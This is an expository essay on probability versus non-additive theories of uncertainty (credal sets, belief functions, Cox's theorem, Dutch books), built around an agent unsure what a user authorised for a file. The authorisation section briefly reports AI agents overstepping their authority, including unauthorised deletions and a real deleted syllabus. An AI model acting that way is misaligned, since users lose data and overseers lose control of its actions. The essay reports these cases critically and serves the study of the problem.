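# Must an Aligned AI's Uncertainty Be Probabilistic? Probability and Its Non-Additive Rivals

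## What does it mean for uncertainty to be additive, and what are the alternatives?

An agent nearly always acts on incomplete knowledge, so it needs a way to track how far its evidence supports each possibility. It usually does this with probability theory, which gives every proposition a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the agent believes it. Credences are additive, meaning that if two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. Andrey Kolmogorov set out the modern axioms in 1933, and since then mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have built several theories that drop or loosen the adding rule. Possibility theory uses the larger of the two degrees instead of their sum. Belief functions can give weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among the members, and the theory of imprecise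 probabilities uses a set of probability distributions instead of one. Fuzzy logic is often grouped with these theories, but it grades how well a vague word fits a thing, not how strongly anyone believes something.

The choice among these theories matters for AI agents that act on someone's behalf. "Aligned" here means that an agent acts as the people it serves intend and reports confidence they can rely on. Developers ask for much the same. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent one of five core values for the company's models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the honesty value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. The standard test of reliable confidence is calibration, which means that about 80% of the statements an agent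 holds with 80% confidence should prove true.

### The axioms

For a finite number of possibilities two axioms are enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) states them compactly. Write Ω for the set of all the ways the world might be, and treat a proposition as the set of those ways that make it true. A probability function p then obeys two rules:

- 0 = p(∅) ≤ p(X) ≤ p(Ω) = 1. The impossible proposition gets 0, the certain one gets 1, and everything else falls between.
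- If X and Y cannot both be true, then p(X or Y) = p(X) + p(Y).

The second rule, additivity, is the main constraint, while the first mainly fixes the scale. Additivity also greatly reduces how many numbers must be specified. With three possible outcomes there are eight events to assess, and the probabilities of any two outcomes determine the probabilities of all eight events.

Because X and not-X exhaust the possibilities, additivity requires p(not-X) to equal 1 − p(X), and this consequence draws most of the criticism. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) points out that if these numbers stand for confidence, low confidence in an event forces high confidence in its opposite. Yet someone who knows almost nothing might reasonably have little confidence in either.

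### What did the user authorise?

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to "sort out" an old report in a shared folder. The user may have authorised (a) deleting the file, (b) only moving it, or (c) neither, perhaps because they just wanted a clearer file name. The agent finds an undated note from the same user saying that nothing in the folder is to be deleted, and judges to degree 0.8 that the note still applies. If it does, it rules out (a) but doesn't help the agent choose between (b) and (c). If the note no longer applies, it is irrelevant to all three. The evidence therefore supports "b or c" to degree 0.8 and provides no other information about what the user authorised.

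Agents often meet this kind of situation and do not handle it especially well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran four AI models through 286 tasks in which a user's request, in ordinary language, set the limits of the agent's authority. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and more reasoning effort barely changed the rate. The test environment left the forbidden actions technically possible, on the principle that being able to delete a file is not permission to delete it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case even closer to the example, in which an agent is casually asked to tidy a folder of five files. It has authority to delete only two, and the other three include a backup of login credentials. The problem also occurs outside test environments. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally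 deletes law professor's entire syllabus* concerns a real user, who also lost a year of lecture notes.

Now suppose the agent uses a single probability distribution and sets p(b or c) = 0.8. Additivity requires p(b) + p(c) = 0.8, so the agent must divide the 0.8 between (b) and (c), but the evidence doesn't determine how. The agent could choose 0.4 and 0.4, or 0.7 and 0.1. It must also give the remaining 0.2 to (a), even though it has found no evidence in favour of deletion.

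How the 0.8 is divided affects what an agent does. Assume that a user who would accept deletion would also accept a move, so that moving the file is safe unless (c) is true. A move is then acceptable with probability 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 under the three divisions, respectively. An agent with any ordinary threshold for acting would move the file under some divisions and leave it alone under others, so its decision would depend on a number that the note did not supply.

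*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) borrows a murder case with the same structure from the mathematician Fabio Cuzzolin. The suspects are Peter, John and Mary. A witness saw a man, but there is a 20% chance that the witness was drunk, so "Peter or John" gets support of 0.8. Probability theory then requires separate figures for Peter and John, a requirement that Manchingal calls "an artificial constraint".

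A defender of probability can fairly reply that it is probably rare to have no evidence that favors (b) or (c) over the other. Detectives know something about Peter and John, and an agent trained on a vast amount of human writing knows something about what people mean by "sort out". This seems right in practice. But the division between (b) and (c) then rests on that further information or, when it runs out, on a convention such as splitting evenly, and the figure 0.4 doesn't show which.

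### Capacities, credal sets and their bounds

The most general alternative is a capacity, which assigns each event a degree from 0 to 1 but need not be additive. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and adding outcomes to an event never lowers its degree. Probability is the additive case, and possibility measures and belief functions are also capacities.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) follows the usual practice of requiring the set to be non-empty, closed and convex, where convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member assigns it, and the upper probability is the largest. Each bound determines the other, because the upper probability of X equals 1 minus the lower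 probability of not-X.

For the file, the natural credal set contains every distribution that gives "b or c" a probability of at least 0.8, because the uncommitted 0.2 might belong anywhere, including on (b) or (c). The table shows the resulting bounds next to the single distribution that splits the 0.8 evenly.

| What the user authorised | Single distribution, even split | Lower probability | Upper probability |
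|---|---|---|---|
| a (delete) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| b (only move) | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| c (neither) | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| a or b | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| a or c | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| b or c | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The lower probabilities of (b) and (c) sum to 0, while "b or c" has a lower probability of 0.8. Their upper probabilities sum to 2, while "b or c" has an upper probability of 1. Bradley (2019), in *Imprecise Probabilities*, splits additivity into two conditions, that the whole gets at least the sum of its parts and that it gets at most that sum. A lower probability satisfies the first, an upper probability satisfies the second, and an ordinary probability function satisfies both.

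The bounds also show which of the agent's conclusions depend on how the 0.8 is divided. The case against deleting the file does not, because every member of the set gives deletion a probability of at most 0.2, but the case for moving it depends entirely on that division. In an earlier edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. Moving the file is such an action, and asking may well help. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the others, though this is a correlation and the agents themselves decided when to ask.

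However, the bounds omit some information about the credal set. In the table, (b) and (c) each range from 0 to 1, but no distribution gives 1 to both, since one must fall as the other rises. Bradley notes that different credal sets can even share all their lower probabilities. The set is therefore a fuller description than the pairs of bounds, which only summarize it.

### Chance, ignorance and vagueness

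People use the word "uncertain" for at least three conditions, and the arguments about additivity bear on them differently.

Chance is variability in the world. If a storage service corrupts one file in ten thousand during transfer, an agent that knows this rate exactly still cannot tell whether a particular file will be corrupted. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatory, and hardly anyone objects to representing it with additive probabilities.

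Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the agent doesn't know, and most of the dispute over additivity concerns it. For example, the user presumably had something in mind in writing "sort out", and one question would settle what it was. Such ignorance is not always sharply distinct from chance, and Bradley allows that the distinction is partly a matter of perspective. Still, treating ignorance as chance can make us seem to know more than we do. Suppose an engineer knows only that each of two quantities lies between 0 and 1, and runs a simulation that draws both independently and evenly from that range. If the system fails exactly when both quantities exceed 0.9, it will fail in about one run in a hundred. The simulation seems to show that failure is rare, but the rarity comes from how the numbers were drawn. Bradley quotes a warning against this inference from the engineers William Oberkampf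 and Jon Helton.

Vagueness is a property of words. The user called the report "old", and the agent may know its age to the day but still be unsure whether eight months counts as old. No further fact about the file will settle that. Bradley's example is "Wayne is bald", said of a man with some hair. Fuzzy logic assigns degrees of fit to such words, but a fit of 0.7 is not a 70% probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes vague evidence from unspecific evidence. Evidence that a coin lands heads "about" two times in three is vague but specific, while evidence that its rate of heads is between two thirds and 1 is definite but unspecific. The undated note is also unspecific, because its content is clear but covers both (b) and (c).

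### Representing, updating, choosing, reporting

A theory of uncertainty must serve four purposes, and it can serve one well and another badly. The table above covers only one of them, representing a state of belief.

Updating is harder. Suppose the user adds, "At least get it out of that folder", which rules out (c). Rescaling the evenly split distribution raises the probability of deletion from 0.2 to one third. The standard rule for a credal set is to update each member separately, which widens the range for deletion from between 0 and 0.2 to between 0 and 1. The upper bound reaches 1 because the set contained a distribution with 0.2 on (a), nothing on (b) and 0.8 on (c), and ruling out (c) leaves all the remaining probability on (a). Belief functions have a different procedure, Dempster's rule, which starts from the same bounds and keeps deletion at no more than 0.2.

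The answers differ because the note, while in force, might have made (c) nearly certain, in which case learning that (c) is false is a sign that the note has lapsed. Updating member by member allows for the most extreme form of this possibility, while Dempster's rule leaves it out and transfers the 0.8 unchanged to (b). Neither answer follows from the representation alone.

Additivity becomes an issue again when the agent has to choose. The belief theorist Philippe Smets proposed that an agent should hold its beliefs as a belief function and, when it must act, spread each undivided weight evenly over the outcomes it covers. Manchingal uses this conversion to get single predictions from a neural network. For the file, it gives about 0.47 each to (b) and (c) and 0.07 to (a). The agent has now divided the weight that its belief function let it leave undivided, though it still has a record that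 the even split was a convention. Other decision rules use the whole set, for instance by comparing how each option fares under the member least favourable to that option.

The last step is to report the uncertainty to the user. "There is a 40% chance that you wanted the file moved" suggests knowledge that the agent lacks. "You probably didn't want it deleted, and I can't tell whether you wanted it moved" is closer to the evidence, and it prompts the user to say whether they wanted the file moved. There is no single correct way to reduce a credal set to one figure. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) uses three summary measures that capture different aspects of the same set. An agent that reports ranges could also avoid ever being wrong by always answering "somewhere between 0 and 1", but that answer would be useless. Calibration compares single figures with frequencies, so it does not directly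 detect this fault.

### A strong and a weak thesis

Defenders of probability make different claims. The strong thesis holds that a rational agent's degrees of belief must be probabilities and that every alternative is a mistake. The statistician Dennis Lindley put it about as strongly as anyone has in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), which argued that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He also issued the challenge that anything the alternatives can do, probability can do better. The first claim needs an argument from principle that covers every possible alternative, while the second can be tested case by case, and an alternative could do better in one case without anyone having found a flaw in the principle.

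The weak thesis holds that probability is one good tool, often the best available, and that other tools may suit other states of evidence. Shafer (1987), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, started from the practical complaint that most applications lack some of the inputs a Bayesian analysis requires. This gives engineers a reason to want belief functions, but it does not show that a reasoner with unlimited time and skill would want them too.

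The two theses require different evidence. A long record of good probabilistic forecasts supports the weak thesis but not the strong one. A proof that any non-additive agent must contradict itself or accept guaranteed losses would support the strong thesis, provided its premises do not assume additivity in some other form. One clear case of reasonable non-additive belief would refute the strong thesis but would not affect the weak one.

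Some critics of precise probability go further and argue that precision is sometimes wrong. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that a reasoner who insists on an exact number for every hypothesis is not "giving evidence its due". Both camps accept that exact credences are an idealisation, but they disagree about what prevents agents from having them. On the orthodox view, the obstacles are limited computing power and self-knowledge, so a sufficiently capable agent would have a definite figure for (b). On the critics' view, even the most capable agent imaginable would lack one if its only evidence were the undated note.

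## Does consistent reasoning lead only to probability?

The strong thesis needs an argument from principle, and the best-known one is a theorem that the American physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. It concerns any scheme that uses numbers to represent how plausible propositions are. If the numbers are consistent with ordinary logic, and different ways of working out the same number always agree, then under some further premises the scheme must be probability theory, possibly on another scale. The agent in the shared folder would then have to divide its 0.8 between (b) and (c), and leaving it undivided would be an error of reasoning.

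The theorem also answered an older objection. Many statisticians held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, which raised the question of why rules for frequencies should govern beliefs about one-off events. *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003) presents the theorem as the answer, because Cox derived the same rules without mentioning frequencies. The preface to *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (Cox, 1961) traces them to a few axioms and Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave "The Cox Theorems" an early chapter in *Probability Theory* (1996) and built a whole approach to statistics on them. *Cox's Theorem*, by Davis, Dixon-Luinenburg and Nesov on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, lists the result beside the argument from losing bets as a reason to treat probability as the standard for good reasoning.

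### The premises

Cox never gathered the assumptions in one place, and later authors have stated them differently. Van Horn's version is among the clearest. Slightly condensed, it has five premises:

- One number: given some information, each proposition has a plausibility that is a single real number, and all certain truths share the highest value.
- Negation: the plausibility of not-A depends only on the plausibility of A, through a function S that never rises when A becomes more plausible.
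- Conjunction: the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, through a function F. F is continuous, and it strictly increases in both inputs, except where one of them is at the bottom of the scale.
- Agreement: logically equivalent propositions get the same number, so two routes to one proposition cannot give different results.
- Universality: the same S and F serve every problem, and the problems are varied enough that three plausibilities in a chain can come as close as we like to any three values.

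Van Horn takes an intuitive defence of the conjunction premise from Jaynes. For "A and B" to be true, B must be true, so the plausibility of B matters. If B is true, the conjunction also requires A to be true, so the plausibility of A given B matters. If B is false, the conjunction is false and A makes no difference.

The separate plausibilities of A and B do not determine the plausibility of "A and B". Suppose A and not-A are equally plausible. Pairing A with itself then gives the same two inputs as pairing A with not-A, but "A and A" is as plausible as A, while "A and not-A" is impossible. Van Horn rules out several other sets of inputs in this way, but four remain. Van Horn concedes that there is "no completely compelling reason" to pick the one Cox used, though it is the simplest of the four and Van Horn knows of no one who has objected to it.

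### From "and" and "not" to multiplication and addition

Take three propositions, and let z be the plausibility of C, y that of B given C, and x that of A given both. There are two ways to reach "A and B and C". An agent can first combine A with B, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in C. Or it can first combine B with C, which gives F(y, z), and then bring in A. The agreement premise makes the results equal:

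F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Mathematicians call this property associativity, and it is very restrictive. The Hungarian mathematician János Aczél proved that every continuous, strictly increasing function with this property is addition on some other scale. That is, there is an increasing function g for which g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y). Exponentials turn sums into products, so if we set w = e^g, then

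w(A and B) = w(A given B) × w(B).

This is the product rule of probability. It also follows that w gives 1 to what is certain and 0 to what is impossible.

The sum rule comes from negation. Since not-not-A is equivalent to A, applying S twice must return the original number. A second condition comes from calculating the plausibility of "B but not A" in two ways. Let y be the rescaled plausibility of B, and x that of "A and B". Starting from B gives y × S(x/y). Starting from "not both A and B", which has plausibility S(x), gives S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)). These must be equal for all x and y. One last rescaling raises every number to a fixed power, chosen so that a proposition as plausible as its negation gets ½. S(x) = 1 − x is then the only function that meets both conditions.

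Additivity follows from the two rules, since "A or B" is the negation of "neither A nor B":

p(A or B) = 1 − p(not-A) × (1 − p(B given not-A)) = p(A) + p(B and not-A).

If A and B cannot both be true, then "B and not-A" is just B, and the two degrees add.

Because of the rescaling, some schemes that look non-additive are not real rivals to probability. For example, an agent might give 0.64 to a proposition and 0.04 to its negation, and 0.25 to each when the evidence is balanced. These numbers do not add up to 1, but their square roots do (0.8 and 0.2, or 0.5 and 0.5), so the agent is using probabilities and reporting their squares. The theorem establishes only this kind of match, called an isomorphism, which is a one-to-one translation that preserves order and operations.

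### Halpern's twelve outcomes

For decades most users of the theorem overlooked a gap in the proof. The argument for associativity covers only values x, y and z that occur together in a chain of propositions. If the agent considers finitely many outcomes, there are only finitely many such chains. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) that F can then fail to be associative for other values.

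The example has twelve outcomes in four groups of three. Each outcome has a weight, and large multipliers (10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁸) keep the groups' weights far apart. The agent's degrees of belief are almost exactly the ordinary probabilities, which are each event's share of the weight. In the first group, outcome 1 has 3/5 of the weight of outcomes 1 and 2 together, that pair has 5/11 of the group's weight, and outcome 1 has 3/11 of the group's weight. So F(3/5, 5/11) must be 3/11. The other groups fix three more values of F.

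| Outcomes | Relative weights | Value of F that the group fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

The last row reflects a tiny weight δ that Halpern moves from outcome 10 to outcome 11 whenever the agent's information leaves outcomes 10, 11 and 12 all open. As a result, combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives 3/19 in one order (first and third rows) but (3 − δ)/19 in the other (second and fourth rows). No F that fits this agent is associative, so no rescaling turns its degrees into probabilities. Yet Halpern proved that a smooth, increasing F fits every value that occurs, as does S(x) = 1 − x.

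The agent never contradicts itself, because no chain among the twelve outcomes contains 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in succession, so it can never calculate the same belief by both routes. But the example gives little support to probability's non-additive rivals, since the agent's degrees of belief are additive for any fixed information. They violate the product rule, which relates the agent's beliefs before it learns something to its beliefs afterwards. Halpern thought the example counted only against one argument for using probability, not against using it, and conjectured that every scheme meeting Cox's assumptions is at least close to a probability.

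### Repairs

The logician Jeff Paris repaired the theorem in 1994 by assuming that the gap never arises. His rigorous proof uses a density premise, much like Van Horn's universality, which makes the chains that occur come arbitrarily close to every possible triple. No single finite set of outcomes can satisfy it. Halpern's follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, called the premise neither natural nor reasonable, since many problems in AI are finite. The same note also corrected a charge against Cox, who had seen that associativity was needed at all values and had assumed it. Halpern thought this assumption made the theorem less persuasive, because a smooth associative F is already multiplication on another scale, regardless of how the numbers relate to belief.

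Van Horn defends universality on the grounds that a logic is useful because it carries over from one subject to the next. Even a single proposition can take infinitely many degrees of plausibility as the information changes. Suppose we know only that a point lies somewhere on the outline of a right triangle of known width and height. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle gets taller. This defence seems to answer Halpern's objection for a general-purpose assistant, which must handle whatever its users bring up. It is less convincing for a device that will only ever weigh a dozen fixed outcomes, or one that grades everything on a five-point scale.

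*What is the plausibility of probability?* (Arnborg and Sjödin, 2015) uses a weaker premise, refinability. If a degree occurs anywhere in the agent's model, the agent must be able to add a new subcase with that degree elsewhere without creating an inconsistency. Halpern's agent fails this test. If it adds a subcase with degree 11/19, a subcase of that with degree 5/11, and a subcase of that with degree 3/5, it can calculate the degree of the innermost subcase in two ways, which give different answers.

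Arnborg and Sjödin report that refinability and their basic assumptions are enough to recover ordinary probability for models with finitely many degrees. For models with infinitely many degrees, the same conditions in general yield only what they call extended probability, which also allows infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than every positive fraction. This is a small departure, since every finite model of this kind has an equivalent in ordinary probability.

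More importantly, Arnborg and Sjödin also consider propositions that cannot be compared. If each proposition gets a single number, then for any two propositions, either one is more plausible or they are equally plausible. Arnborg and Sjödin allow degrees of plausibility that are only partly ordered. They conclude that a set of extended probability distributions can then represent the agent's beliefs, with one proposition more plausible than another when every distribution in the set ranks it higher. They assumed this step in 2003. Their 2015 version proves it informally, provided that the degrees fit into a number system with well-behaved addition and multiplication. In the shared folder example, "b or c" then ranks above (a), while (b) and (c) have no order. So relaxing Cox's first premise while keeping the algebra leads to something very like a credal set. It does not lead to lower and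 upper probabilities alone, because these bounds lose information about the set and do not fit the algebra.

### The premises that rivals reject

Belief functions and possibility measures both break the negation premise, as the shared folder example shows. The lower probabilities in the earlier table form a belief function. It gives 0 to both (a) and (b), but 0.8 to not-(a) and 0 to not-(b). Two propositions with the same degree have negations with different degrees, so no function S exists. The upper probabilities form a possibility measure, which fails in the same way. Both (b) and "b or c" have possibility 1, but the possibility of not-(b) is 1 and that of (a), the negation of "b or c", is 0.2. A possibility of 1 means only that nothing counts against a proposition, so its negation can have any possibility from 0 to 1.

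These theories therefore give each proposition two numbers, one for the support it has and one for the support its negation has. Van Horn recounts Shafer's argument for this, which uses the example of life around the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about the question might give "life" and "no life" a probability of one half each. But if the possibilities are listed as "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", an even split gives life only one third. Van Horn replies that the two lists reflect different information, because whoever draws up the second already knows that life requires planets.

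That reply removes the inconsistency, but it does not show that either figure is right, and Van Horn grants that Bayesians have too many competing ways to represent ignorance. The remaining defence of the single number is practical. It is the simplest option, and it lets an agent choose by maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. These are good engineering reasons, but they support only the weak thesis.

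The result also depends more than it seems to on the requirement that F strictly increase. An agent could use only three grades: 0 for what it has ruled out, 1 for what is certain, and ½ for everything still open. Negation is S(x) = 1 − x, and the grade of "A and B" is the smaller of the grade of B and the grade of A given B. Taking the smaller number is continuous and associative, so every way of calculating a conjunction's grade gives the same result. But with (a), (b) and (c) all open, (b), (c) and "b or c" all get ½, and no rescaling can make these equal grades additive unless (b) and (c) are impossible. The agent is therefore consistent without being probabilistic, though it is crude and wastes evidence. Halpern credits Didier Dubois and Henri Prade with a 1990 example that uses the same two functions. Van Horn confirms that strictness is essential, since the minimum satisfies all the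 other premises.

### A derivation of possibility theory

If changing one premise allows the minimum as a rule for "and", a similar set of axioms might yield possibility theory. Jah (2026) offers such a derivation in an appendix to *The Geometry of Knowing*. The paper is mainly about the conditions under which possibilistic reasoning becomes probabilistic as evidence accumulates. The appendix's axioms keep a function F for "and", which need not strictly increase, and a function G for "not", with G(0) = 1, G(1) = 0, and G applied twice returning the original number. Jah then sets F to the minimum and concludes that the degree of "A or B" is the larger of the degrees of A and B, as in possibility theory.

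The derivation fails for two reasons. First, the minimum is an extra assumption, so the axioms would at best permit possibility theory, not lead to it. Second, the step to "or" replaces the degree of not-A given not-B with the degree of not-A alone. The three-grade agent shows that this replacement matters. It satisfies all of Jah's axioms with F as the minimum, yet gives ½ to (b), ½ to not-(b), and 1 to "(b) or not-(b)".

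Worse, the negation axiom and the rule of the larger degree together allow only the degrees 0 and 1, so an agent that follows both can't express any uncertainty. "A or not-A" is certain, so the rule requires one of the two to have degree 1, and the axiom then gives the other degree 0. Jah's own worked example violates the axiom from the start, because it begins with total ignorance, where every state has possibility 1. The proof of the paper's main theorem doesn't use the appendix, but the appendix doesn't give possibility theory a counterpart to Cox's theorem.

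### The logic underneath

Cox's proof also relies on classical logic, in which every proposition is either true or false. For instance, the condition that S applied twice returns the original number comes from treating not-not-A as equivalent to A. The philosopher Mark Colyvan argued in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004) that, because of such assumptions, the theorem does not show that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. According to the blog Vukutu, Colyvan found these assumptions inappropriate for many domains, perhaps most.

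Van Horn responds by restricting the theorem to propositions that are definitely true or false. This excludes "Jim is tall" but allows "Mary said that Jim is tall", from which an agent can reason about Jim's height. Another response is to keep probability but change the logic. *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (Weatherson, 2003) defines a family of probability functions for any given logic, the usual ones being those for classical logic. This partly concedes the critics' point. In intuitionistic logic, "A or not-A" is not a law, so its probability can be below 1, and the probabilities of A and not-A can then add up to less than 1.

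Colyvan's objection limits where the theorem applies, but it has little bearing on the shared folder example, where classical logic fits because exactly one of (a), (b) and (c) is true. The agent's difficulty is that the note gives no figure for (b), which is an objection to using a single number.

### Which agents the theorem covers

Recent work still states the conclusion without these limits. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues, 2026), a review for engineers, calls Bayesian probability "mathematically proven as the unique, consistent approach for inference under uncertainty". A footnote gives Cox's assumptions as real-valued degrees, agreement with classical logic in the limit of certainty, and identical results from equivalent lines of reasoning. The three-grade agent meets all three conditions and is not probabilistic, so these assumptions are not enough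 to support the claim.

Once repaired, Cox's approach still proves something substantial. Suppose a designer wants an agent to attach one confidence score to every claim, to let that score fix its confidence in the opposite claim, to become more confident in "A and B" whenever either part gains support, and to use the same rules on every topic. The scores must then be probabilities on some scale, so the designer cannot also have non-additive scores. But the theorem does not determine the scores themselves. It would make this agent divide the 0.8 between (b) and (c), but 0.4 and 0.4 would satisfy it, and so would 0.7 and 0.1.

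An agent that measures support for a claim separately from support for its negation, or that leaves some claims unranked, rejects the first premise, so the theorem does not show that it is inconsistent. To show that such an agent is irrational, a defender of the strong thesis has to show that its beliefs have some bad result, such as losing bets or avoidable inaccuracy.

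## Do losing bets or avoidable inaccuracy rule out non-additive beliefs?

Degrees of belief affect what an agent will pay for a bet, so faulty ones might lose it money. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in 1926 that a cunning bettor could win, whatever happened, against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on the same idea. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss.

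### Two tickets

Let a ticket on A pay $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false. The argument assumes that an agent with credence 0.6 in A regards $0.60 as a fair price for this ticket, and so will buy or sell it at that price. If the agent also has credence 0.6 in not-A, a bookmaker can sell it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent loses $0.20 whether or not A is true. If both credences are 0.3, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead. The agent receives $0.60 but pays out $1, losing $0.40. To rule out both losses, the agent's credences in A and not-A must add to 1.

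The same method enforces additivity for any two propositions that can't both be true. In the shared folder, the note supports "b or c" to degree 0.8 but gives (b) and (c) no support of their own. If the agent used these degrees of support as its prices for $1 tickets, a bookmaker could sell it a ticket on "b or c" for $0.80 and take tickets on (b) and (c) from it for nothing. If (b) or (c) is true, the agent collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. If (a) is true, no ticket pays. Either way, the agent loses $0.80.

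Obeying the probability axioms would be no advantage if it also led to sure losses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss at prices that obey the axioms.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

The argument assumes that the agent buys and sells each ticket at the same price. Suppose instead that it will buy a ticket on A for at most $0.30 and sell one for at least $0.70, and that it has the same two prices for not-A. If it buys both tickets, it pays at most $0.60 and collects $1. If it sells both, it receives at least $1.40 and pays out $1. No combination of bets at these prices guarantees it a loss, even though neither its buying prices nor its selling prices add up to $1.

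The statistician Cedric Smith proposed separate prices in 1961, and Peter Walley made them the basis of a full theory in 1991. Write L(X) for the highest price at which the agent will buy a ticket on X, and U(X) for the lowest at which it will sell one. Selling a ticket on X for $0.70 has the same results as buying one on not-X for $0.30, so U(X) = 1 − L(not-X). Walley then sets two conditions:

- Avoiding sure loss: no finite combination of bets that the agent accepts loses money in every case.
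- Coherence: the bets that the agent accepts never commit it to paying more for a ticket than its stated buying price.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose it will pay $0.30 for a ticket on (b) and $0.30 for one on (c), but only $0.50 for one on "b or c". It can't be made to lose for certain, but buying the first two tickets amounts to paying $0.60 for the third. Its price of $0.50 is therefore too low by its own standards.

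In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) restate both conditions in terms of probabilities. The agent avoids sure loss exactly when at least one probability distribution puts the expected value of every bet between the agent's buying and selling prices for it. The agent is coherent exactly when those prices are the lowest and highest expected values across some credal set. Ordinary probability is the special case in which the two prices are always equal.

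This weaker standard still excludes some non-additive beliefs. An agent that would pay $0.40 for a ticket on each of (a), (b) and (c) would spend $1.20 to get back $1. But the lower and upper probabilities in the shared folder example meet the standard, and so does any belief function used to set buying prices or any possibility measure used to set selling prices. The Dutch book argument therefore rules out probability's main rivals only if rationality requires a single price for both buying and selling.

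According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jon Williamson argues that a single price makes sense as a standard for credence, but separate buying and selling prices do not. An example in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, lends this some support. If a bookmaker expects to bet against an expert who already knows whether A is true, the safe course is to buy at 0 and sell at 1. The bookmaker sets those prices out of fear of the expert, so they reveal nothing about the bookmaker's own view of A. However, single prices can be manipulated too. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a bookmaker who thinks A is worth $0.50 but announces $0.70 because he expects the other side to value it at $0.75. These cases seem to count more against using prices to measure belief at all than against using two prices.

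The philosopher Adam Elga has pointed out that a two-price agent's caution may also lead it to turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit.

### What is wrong with a sure loss?

An agent with non-additive credences loses nothing if it declines to bet, and it might even make money if it does bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek observed that a kindly bookmaker could take the other side of every transaction. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would then sell both tickets for $1.20 in total and be sure to gain $0.20. Hájek called this a "Czech book". If possible losses are a reason to obey the axioms, possible gains look like an equally good reason to break them.

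Hájek also restored the argument by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will then buy both tickets at $0.40 each, and it too is sure to gain $0.20. So any agent can make a sure gain if it is offered the right bets, but only agents that break the axioms will accept bets that guarantee a loss.

This still doesn't explain why a possible loss should matter to an agent that never meets a hostile bookmaker. The better answer is that the possible loss is a sign of inconsistency, which is present even if nobody bets. A ticket on (b) together with a ticket on (c) pays the same as a ticket on "b or c". Someone who values the pair at nothing and the single ticket at $0.80 has valued the same thing in two ways, and Ramsey called it absurd for a choice to depend on how the options are described.

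But the argument does require the values of bets to add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, since losing both would mean walking home. Measuring the bets in units of value instead of dollars helps, but it doesn't remove the assumption. The philosopher Brian Hedden found a deeper problem in the usual rule for valuing a bet. The rule weights the agent's winnings if H is true by its credence in H, and its losses if H is false by 1 minus that credence. This assumes that the credences in H and not-H add up to 1, which is a large part of what the argument is meant to prove.

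### Norton's charge of circularity

The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Why Not Bayes*, holds that every proof that beliefs must be probabilities must fail. The premises of a valid proof are at least as strong as its conclusion, so such a proof has to assume its conclusion, or something stronger, from the start. Defending those premises requires further premises, which can be questioned in the same way.

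Norton traces the problem in the Dutch book argument to the notion of a fair price. Suppose an agent makes the same bet many times, at price q and stake S, on propositions that prove true with long-run frequency p. Its average gain per bet is (p − q)S. If the price is fair, the agent should do equally well on either side of the bet, so the average must stay the same when S changes sign, which requires q = p. Fair prices are therefore frequencies, which are additive.

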